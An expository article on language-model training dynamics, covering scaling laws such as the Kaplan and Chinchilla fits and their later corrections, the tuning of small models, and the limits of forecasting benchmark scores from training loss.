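# Training dynamics at scale and what they imply for forecasting AI capabilities

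## Training, generalisation and the kinds of forecast

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on examples. A large language model is a neural network that predicts text and has billions of parameters. "Training dynamics" refers to how a network's prediction error, abilities and internal structure change during training, and how those changes differ as developers build larger networks and train them on more data.

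Training dynamics matter for forecasting because a large training run is expensive and developers usually do it only once. To predict what the finished model will do, forecasters have to reason from smaller models, the early part of the run, or existing models.

### How developers train a language model

A training run has four ingredients, in the account that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give of it: a network architecture, a dataset, an objective that measures performance and a rule for updating the parameters. For a language model the dataset is text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The objective is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact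 followed:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and N for the number of tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69; if it gives one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. A lower loss is better, but no model reaches zero on ordinary text because people do not write predictably enough.

Training starts from random parameters and repeats one step. The computer takes a batch of text, works out the loss on it, and finds the gradient, which is the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

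θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. The learning rate, batch size and other settings that developers choose before the run are its hyperparameters. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. At intervals, developers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that they can test it later. They can record every parameter and every gradient, but training is still hard to predict. Simon and colleagues attribute this to complexity, because the ingredients interact nonlinearly across a very large number of dimensions.

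*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. The larger model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, or a little under 700,000 updates. Its learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0006, then declined along a cosine curve towards a tenth of that. Training took nine and a half days on 512 graphics processors and another 35 days on 1,024.

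Such an effort is usually measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the run uses. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the institute's previous generation of models, estimates this with a rule of thumb, six times the number of tokens times the number of parameters. For the 32-billion-parameter model that gives roughly 10²⁴ operations. The project took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished reasoning model, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost $2.75 million.

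Most of that time went into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text of all kinds. Developers now often add a shorter stage after it. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and the final tuning that mixes more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and written instructions, into the general text. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on 100 billion tokens of this kind of mix, then on another 100 billion from a mix rich in long documents. In post-training, the model imitated worked examples, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning.

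In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to each problem instead of learning to copy a text, and a program scores each answer. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0; for a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. The update makes tokens more likely if they come from answers that scored above the group's average, and less likely if they come from the others. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the Olmo procedure drops the group, so the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. Theory offers less guidance here than in pretraining, as Ettinger and colleagues concede, and they had to run post-training stages several times to find good hyperparameters.

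### Fitting the training data and generalising

A network fits its training data when it makes few errors on that data. It generalises when it also makes few errors on examples it was not trained on, which researchers check with a test set kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error rates on the training data and the test set.

Classical statistical learning theory guarantees that the gap between performance on the training sample and on new cases will be small if the class of models has limited capacity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains capacity as how flexibly a class can fit any data whatever. A straight line, for example, cannot separate arbitrary sets of points. If it does separate good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness in a large enough sample, it will probably classify the next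 mango correctly too. A class flexible enough to fit anything gives no such assurance, because it would have fitted any other sample equally well.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested which of these descriptions fits modern networks. They took CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that no rule connected images to labels. They then trained standard image networks on the scrambled set with the same hyperparameters as for the true labels. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The accuracies below, in per cent, come from runs without the usual measures against overfitting.

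| Network and data | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three-layer perceptron, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than guessing, which gets 10% on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Yet on CIFAR10 their training scores were almost the same as those of networks trained on the correct labels, and training did not take much longer. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) wrote in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about test performance.

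The networks had more than enough weights to do this. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d features each. For CIFAR10, with images cropped as in their experiments, that is about 102,000 weights, and the small Inception network had 1.65 million. When they scrambled only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of scrambled labels. The same network could evidently learn the real pattern and also memorise the exceptions.

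When trained on true labels, the networks generalised well above chance even without regularisers, which are techniques that discourage a network from fitting noise, such as a penalty on large parameters or random cropping of the images. Adding regularisers raised test accuracy by 3 points for the small Inception network and 18 for the ImageNet one. The ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels when it was trained with a parameter penalty and dropout, another regulariser.

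None of this refutes the classical theorems, but such networks do not meet their conditions, so the theorems cannot explain why the networks generalise. Researchers disagree about how much remains unexplained. Many appeal to gradient descent's built-in bias towards simple solutions. Zhang and colleagues showed that for linear models gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest parameters, but they also found a case in which a change to the input images nearly doubled the size of the parameters while test error fell by half. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the appeal to simplicity incomplete because they know of no theorem that links an individual model's simplicity to its performance on new data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues, by contrast, that decades-old frameworks explain much of this behaviour if a model class can combine flexibility with a bias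 towards some solutions. Both sides accept that a near-perfect training score is not by itself evidence of generalisation and that performance on new data must be measured, which matters more for forecasting than their disagreement.

The image networks trained on the same pictures many times, whereas the Olmo 3 schedule called for a single pass through its pretraining mix. Most of the text in a batch is then new to the model, so the training loss behaves much like a test score. The distinction between training loss and test score matters again for text that the mix repeats, and in later stages with several passes over a small dataset. A low loss on web text also does not show whether the model can solve an equation.

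### What changes during a run, and with size

The best way to see how a training run progresses is to repeat it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers fifty pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 154 checkpoints per run. For roughly the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, the models answered multiple-choice questions more or less at random. Accuracy then began to climb at about the same step regardless of size or seed, and other researchers have found certain internal mechanisms forming at around the same point.

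Later, between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy dropped in every size except the largest, and most sharply in the smallest. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found a similar pattern in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, where they compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in seed. The models' predictions first became more similar, then diverged. The larger models' predictions slowly converged again, but the smaller models' never did. A small model is therefore a fair guide to the early part of a larger model's training, but a poorer guide to the rest.

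Some abilities hardly appear in models below a certain size. *How2Everything* (2026) lists scores on How2Bench, a test of how-to instructions, for successive checkpoints of the OLMo 2 models. Over pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.06 to 1.59, while the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 0.09 to 10.43.

### Three kinds of forecast

The most controlled kind of forecast uses small models to predict a larger one. A developer trains a series of small models with the same recipe, measures how the loss falls as size increases, and extends the curve to the size it plans to build. Researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law. Ettinger and colleagues used small models more loosely, to choose between datasets. Their experiments went up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and they applied a recipe they had developed on models of 7 billion parameters or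 fewer to the 32-billion-parameter model. Models at the experimental scale often score no better than chance in mathematics and code, so the team instead measured the probability a small model gave to the correct written answer.

Forecasts of this sort assume that the training recipe stays the same and that the relation found among small models also holds for larger ones. In practice the recipe changes somewhat. For example, the larger Olmo 3 model had twice the peak learning rate and twice the batch size of the smaller one.

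A developer can also use the early part of a run to forecast the rest, for example by extrapolating the loss curve from a third of the way through. This assumes that the data and learning-rate schedule will resemble those at the start, and that nothing will go wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues found sudden loss spikes in two of fifty runs. Both were among the ten runs at 410 million parameters, too few to tell whether model size played a role. The researchers also report early signs of such instability in statistics of the model's parameters.

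Planned changes in training can also make an extrapolation wrong. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gained 1.6 points on How2Bench in the last fifth of its pretraining. Midtraining then raised its score from 10.43 to 22.29, a gain that nobody could have predicted from the pretraining curve.

Outsiders don't see the small experiments or the loss curves, so they mostly forecast from released models to future ones. They might plot the best score on a mathematics test against release date over several years and extend the line to predict next year's score. This assumes that developers will keep adding compute and improving their methods at the same pace as before, and that the test will keep measuring the same thing.

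The Olmo models show that capabilities can change greatly while model size stays the same. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.9%, while Olmo 3.1, with the same number of parameters, scored 78.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model because it reasons at length before answering and the older one does not, but a trend line based on parameter count leaves out this kind of change in method. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the score fell from 37.2% for OLMo 2 to 30.9% for Olmo 3.1.

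Research on training dynamics can help forecasters with two questions. The first is which of several quantities anyone can predict: the loss, the score on a particular test, when an ability appears, or what a model will store from its training text. The second is whether larger models fail less or fail differently. Average accuracy doesn't answer the second question, because two models can make about the same number of mistakes but on different test questions. In the runs of van der Wal and colleagues, models of the same size usually reached similar accuracy whatever their seed, but agreement between their individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

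## Predicting training loss from smaller models

Of the quantities a forecaster might want to know in advance, the loss behaves most regularly. It falls smoothly as developers add parameters and text, and each doubling helps a little less than the one before. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the formula that most researchers now use to describe this:

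L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and L the loss at the end of the run. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to finished runs. Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. With their exponents, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21% and doubling the tokens cuts the third by 18%.

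### The best split of a compute budget

Because training compute is roughly C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. A larger model gets less text. To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, a 1% increase in model size lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data. Combining the condition with C = 6ND gives three power laws:

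N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the best model size and the best amount of data both grow as the square root of compute. The third law forecasts the loss a model should reach when its compute budget is divided well between model size and data.

As an example, take the budget of Chinchilla, the model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their results. By the rule above it used 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Their remaining constants are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, which give these values at the best split:

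| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.102 | 0.122 | 1.918 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 116 billion | 8.4 trillion | 0.072 | 0.085 | 1.850 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.067, or 3.5%. The part of the loss above E shrinks by 30%, but that part is only 12% of the loss at the smaller budget. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 14.7% to 15.7%.

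The predicted loss also changes little near the best split between model size and training data. Chinchilla's actual split gives 1.921 on the same formula, 0.003 above the minimum. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens with a similar compute budget, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.967. A developer can therefore misjudge the best model size by a wide margin and still get close to the lowest predicted loss.

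### What the 2024 re-fit changed

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, the third of which was fitting the formula. In the other two, they estimated the best model size more directly from the training runs, and both methods supported about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla. The fitted formula gives a higher ratio, nearly 60 in the example above and about 70 according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024).

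Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a figure in the paper, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. They fitted the same formula to these points and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these constants the best ratio is again about 20 tokens per parameter, so the third method agrees with the other two.

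Besiroglu and colleagues traced the original error to two causes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as one of the original study's lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also explains why the paper reported such a narrow range for the exponent relating model size to compute, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

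The correction supports the advice on model size, but it also shows how sensitive the predicted loss can be to the fitted constants. The old and new constants were fitted to largely the same experiments. At 10²¹ operations, within the range of those experiments, they give nearly the same loss, 2.295 and 2.306. At the budget of Chinchilla, the model the experiments were meant to plan, they give 1.918 and 1.974. That gap of 0.056 is almost as large as the reduction in loss that the old constants predict from ten times the compute.

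### Opposite advice on model size and data

The 20-token rule reversed earlier advice. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that the loss of models trained at OpenAI, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, followed power laws over many orders of magnitude. It concluded that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73, and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about five times as large and train it on about twice as much text.

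Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, and several larger models that followed used about the same amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents close to 0.5 for both model size and training text, so ten times the compute calls for about three times the parameters and three times the text. They trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a collection of test texts, and answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

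This was good evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but weaker evidence for the exact exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at that scale. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), and they found that this change improved the loss by itself. Because the minimum is so shallow, a model of 40 billion parameters might have done about as well.

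Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. A model whose schedule ended at that point would have reached a lower loss, so short runs looked worse than necessary. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the older result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent of the best model size on a web-text dataset after each change.

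| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Constant learning rate after warmup, other settings tuned for each model size | 0.497 |

Kaplan and colleagues left a language model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, out of their compute counts. This hardly matters for large models, but it understates the compute of the smallest ones by around 90%. They also fixed the warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its peak, at 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For some small models, that was longer than the entire best run. Those models needed extra text to get past the warmup, so the best amount of data looked too high at small budgets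 and appeared to grow too slowly as budgets increased. Their large batches had a similar effect, because they left small models with only a few hundred updates.

Matching the learning-rate decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought it essential. The final set-up used no decay and still agreed with their result. Decay lowers the loss, by more at larger compute budgets, but doesn't much change the best split between parameters and data.

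Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached part of the same explanation by calculation. They used the loss formula fitted to the Chinchilla data to simulate training curves for 20 models in the size range of the older study. They then counted parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had, without the embedding layers that hold an entry for each token in the vocabulary. Depending on which set of constants they used, the exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, close to the published 0.73. They also trained five very small models, and those runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

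Pearce and Song call parameter counting the primary cause of the gap, whereas in the experiments of Porian and colleagues it accounts for less than half. The two groups differ partly because they started from different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88 and reduced it to 0.73 with a correction for batch size. Pearce and Song tried to explain the corrected figure, and Porian and colleagues the raw one. Both groups end up near 0.5, and neither found that the learning-rate schedule explains the difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives the older explanation, that Kaplan and colleagues went wrong by relying on the early part of training.

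Kaplan and colleagues also used a formula without an irreducible loss, E, so their predicted loss would eventually fall to zero. They knew this could not continue, and estimated that the laws would break down at or before about 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Pearce and Song recommend always including E, because a curve fitted without it has a different slope. Kaplan and colleagues found that the total loss falls as C^−0.057, but with the re-fitted constants the part above E falls as C^−0.178.

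### Why small models are hard to tune

The Kaplan episode led some researchers to conclude that scaling laws are unreliable below about 100 million parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that model size was not the real problem. They fitted the loss formula to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked it at 67 million and 134 million, and tested it at 268 million. At each size they randomly sampled the learning rate, batch size, warmup, weight decay and three other hyperparameters, trying more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest.

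Whether a scaling law appeared depended on the number of combinations tried at each model size. Lourie and colleagues saw no law with 4 combinations, and with 16 the losses were still too noisy to fit. A clear curve emerged with 64, but it predicted the losses of larger models poorly. The fitted curve gave accurate predictions only with 256. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Learning rate decay cut the squared error of the predictions at 268 million parameters by 98%, but a recognisable law appeared without it.

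Tuning matters so much because the formula describes the best loss a model of a given size can reach, and a small model rarely reaches it with randomly chosen settings. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. (Bits per character is the total loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the number of characters, so it does not depend on how the text is split into tokens.) Four random tries have a 28% chance of including a setting that good at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger one. The small model needs about 16 tries to match that. Even this margin is generous, because at about four characters per token it equals roughly 0.3 on the loss scale of the worked example, several times the gain from a tenfold increase in compute in that example.

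These percentages reflect the shape of the loss surface near the best setting. It resembles a bowl that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Only the steep directions matter for tuning, and their number, k, is the effective number of hyperparameters. Ignoring noise between runs, the chance that a random setting gives a loss within a small amount t of the best is proportional to t^(k/2). Halving t cuts this chance to a quarter of its value if k is 4, but only to about 70% if k is 1. Lourie and colleagues estimate that k falls towards 1 as models grow, and that longer training affects it less. They do not derive this pattern from theory, and they note that scaling the hyperparameters differently with model size might change it.

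Porian and colleagues had also found that shortening the warmup and tuning the other settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at their smallest budgets but made little difference at the largest. Bad tuning therefore raises the small models' losses more than the large models', which makes the curve look steeper than it is and the forecast too optimistic. After they tuned each model size, a power law with a floor fitted their losses and extrapolated well, but without the tuning it extrapolated badly.

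Small models can be tuned thoroughly because each run takes little compute. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so a single run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

### Why extrapolation compounds small errors

Despite their success at 268 million parameters, Lourie and colleagues advise against extending such curves much further. They drew several independent samples of 128 runs per size from the same experiments and fitted a law to each. The curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, mainly because their estimates of E differed.

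The second and third terms of the formula are large for a small model, so a fit with a slightly higher E and slightly steeper exponents can match the observed losses almost equally well. As N and D grow, those two terms shrink towards zero and the prediction approaches E, the constant that is measured worst in small runs. The two fits to the Chinchilla data differ in this way, with E at 1.69 in one and 1.82 in the other.

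An error of this kind can even reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, which differ in whether each layer rescales its signals before or after its main computation. Rescaling before gave the better curve over the sizes they trained and was easier to tune. The extrapolated curves eventually crossed, making the other version better, if each version had its own E, but did not cross if both shared one. They could not tell from the measured losses which assumption was right, so they based their choice of version on the curves near the data.

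A more flexible formula may not remove the problem. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative to adding the two penalties separately. When fitted to one full set of training runs, the new formula roughly halved the Chinchilla formula's error within the fitted range, from 0.77 to 0.41. On the most distant predictions, the two formulas had similar errors, 2.46 and 2.32, both far higher than within the fitted range. But when the fit used a more limited selection of the same runs, the new formula's error on distant predictions was much lower, 1.57 against 9.82, so the choice of formula can still matter when data are limited.

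### What a loss forecast can promise

Under good conditions, a loss forecast can be accurate when it extrapolates moderately beyond the compute used in the fit. Porian and colleagues used their scaling laws to choose the size, learning rate and batch size of a 901-million-parameter model, then trained it once on about three times the compute of their largest earlier runs. Its loss was 2.943, which fell on the predicted trend. The test at 268 million parameters by Lourie and colleagues extrapolated further, to about 64 times the compute of the largest models in the fit. Frontier developers often need to forecast further than that, and those forecasts should come with a range that includes the uncertainty in E.

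The small and large models must use the same data. E depends on the text and on how the tokeniser divides it, so a loss of 1.9 on one dataset cannot be compared with 1.9 on another. The best split of compute between model size and data can also change with the dataset. The company DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on a dataset where Porian and colleagues found 0.518. DeepSeek attributed its result to the quality of the data, while Porian and colleagues suspect that its runs repeated some of the text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that made less than one full pass through the data, so it does not cover repetition.

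The training recipe, including the architecture, the optimiser and the shape of the learning-rate schedule, must also stay the same or change with model size according to a rule tested in the small runs. The forecast therefore applies to only one stage of training, and midtraining and reinforcement learning each need their own curve.

The loss formula takes any combination of N and D, so the forecast does not depend on following the 20-token rule. That rule minimises the loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers now train small models on far more text than the rule suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists about 1,875 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. A forecaster who wants to use the formula at such ratios needs to fit it to small runs at similar ratios.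 At the other extreme, Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs with very little text per parameter out of their main fit because the losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute.

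## From training loss to benchmark scores

A developer who has forecast a model's loss still doesn't know how many exam questions or programming problems the model will solve. Researchers call such tests downstream tasks, and they call a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule a benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to forecast both the loss and a benchmark score for the same large model.

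### The GPT-4 forecasts

GPT-4 was too large for OpenAI to tune by trial and error, so the company forecast its performance by fitting curves to smaller models trained the same way. To forecast the loss, it fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is a floor like the irreducible loss E, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the fitted curve.

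The benchmark was HumanEval, in which a model writes Python functions and a program checks whether they work. A model can attempt each problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI fitted the following formula to models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−E_P[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

Here E_P is the average over a set of problems P, and α and k are positive constants. Averaging logarithms gives extra weight to the problems that a model rarely solves. For example, pass rates of 90% and 1% on two problems have an ordinary average of 45.5%, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 9.5%.

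OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It registered its predictions before training ended. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored lower than predicted.

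These forecasts extrapolated a long way, but they covered a narrow range of abilities. The formula only works for pass rates above zero, so OpenAI restricted it to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI was therefore forecasting how reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally. Outsiders cannot reproduce the forecasts, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute.

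OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by the odds at the time or by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had scored worse, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the point between training loss and benchmark scores at which the regularity of the loss disappears. They tested five model families, with 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

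Evaluators usually score such benchmarks from the model's probabilities and do not ask it to write an answer. They start with the log-probability of the right answer, which is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed. Exponentiating it gives the plain probability. They then divide by the total probability of all the options listed in the question:

share of right answer = p(right answer) / Σᵢ p(option i)

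The model scores 1 on a question if the right answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average of these scores over all questions.

The table gives a worked example with one four-option question and three imaginary models of increasing size. The probabilities of the options add up to much less than 1 because each model also assigns probability to every other possible continuation of the text.

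| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Wrong answer D | Loss on right answer | Share of right answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.22 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 3.22 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Large | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.53 | 0.40 | 0 |

The small and medium models give the right answer the same probability and the same share of the four options' total. The medium model gets the question wrong only because it has moved probability from C and D to B. The large model gives the right answer twice the probability, which clearly improves the loss, but it still gets the question wrong. A model always picks the right answer when that answer has more than half of the total, and with four options it never does when that answer has less than a quarter. Between those limits, the score depends on how the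 model divides the rest among the wrong answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated, for each question, how closely each quantity tracked training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced that figure to about 40%. Converting the resulting shares to scores of 0 or 1 lowered the correlations further. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

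The Brier score changes gradually where accuracy jumps, but it did not solve the problem. It adds up the squared differences between the share of probability the model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. It therefore also depends on the wrong options, and its correlation with compute was about as weak as that of the shares.

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the difficulty either. If a model shifts probability from one wrong option to another, its score changes only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. Shifts in opposite directions therefore have unequal effects and need not cancel out. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found some reason to think this is possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tended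 to rise together as compute increased. But at any given probability for the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they did not show that forecasters could extrapolate it.

HumanEval has no list of wrong options, so this mechanism does not apply to it. That may partly explain why OpenAI's forecast worked.

### How often scores follow a regular curve

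Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often benchmark scores are predictable in practice. They re-analysed 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several text collections. In the regular case, the score is a simple function of the loss:

y = a·exp(cx) + b

Here y is the score, x is the loss on validation text (held out of training to measure the model), and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed such a curve closely. On the other 28, scores were very noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse with scale, or climbed along an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning.

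The figure describes one collection of tasks and is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. But the collection was not unusual, and it included widely used tests such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

Researchers compare models trained on different data by their loss on the same validation text. Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the choice of this text could change which training data looked better. When they measured loss on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on C4 and models trained on another collection, RedPajama, followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag performance. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, RedPajama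 looked better when they used web text for validation, but C4 looked better when they used code.

Both comparisons used the same models and benchmark scores, and only the loss on the horizontal axis changed. A model that has seen little code probably has a high loss on code, which moves its curve sideways without affecting how well it completes a passage about everyday life.

Details of the test mattered as well. Ten tasks appeared both in the data from Gadre and colleagues and in DataDecide, a set of training runs by Magnusson and colleagues. Lourie, Hu and Cho measured both sets of models on the same validation text and describe three tasks whose trends differed:

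- On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one set and followed a clean curve in the other. The two projects had used different numbers of answer options, along with other differences in models and prompts.
- On BoolQ, the DataDecide models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was clearer in the other set, which covered a wider one.
- On MMLU, the broad set of exam questions, scores improved in both sets, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed greatly.

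They excluded another of the ten tests, SIQA, which covers social reasoning, because one version of the testing software had wrong answers in its answer key. All of this evidence comes from two projects, which may share biases. The researchers also acknowledge that better measurement and fitting methods could make more tasks predictable.

### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Researchers at Apple reached a more favourable result later in 2025. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. When they kept the number of tokens per parameter at 20, a formula with two fitted constants described accuracy on twelve benchmarks well:

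−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy and C the training compute, while A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first corrected for guessing:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

On a test with four options, where guessing gets 25%, an accuracy of 62.5% becomes 0.5.

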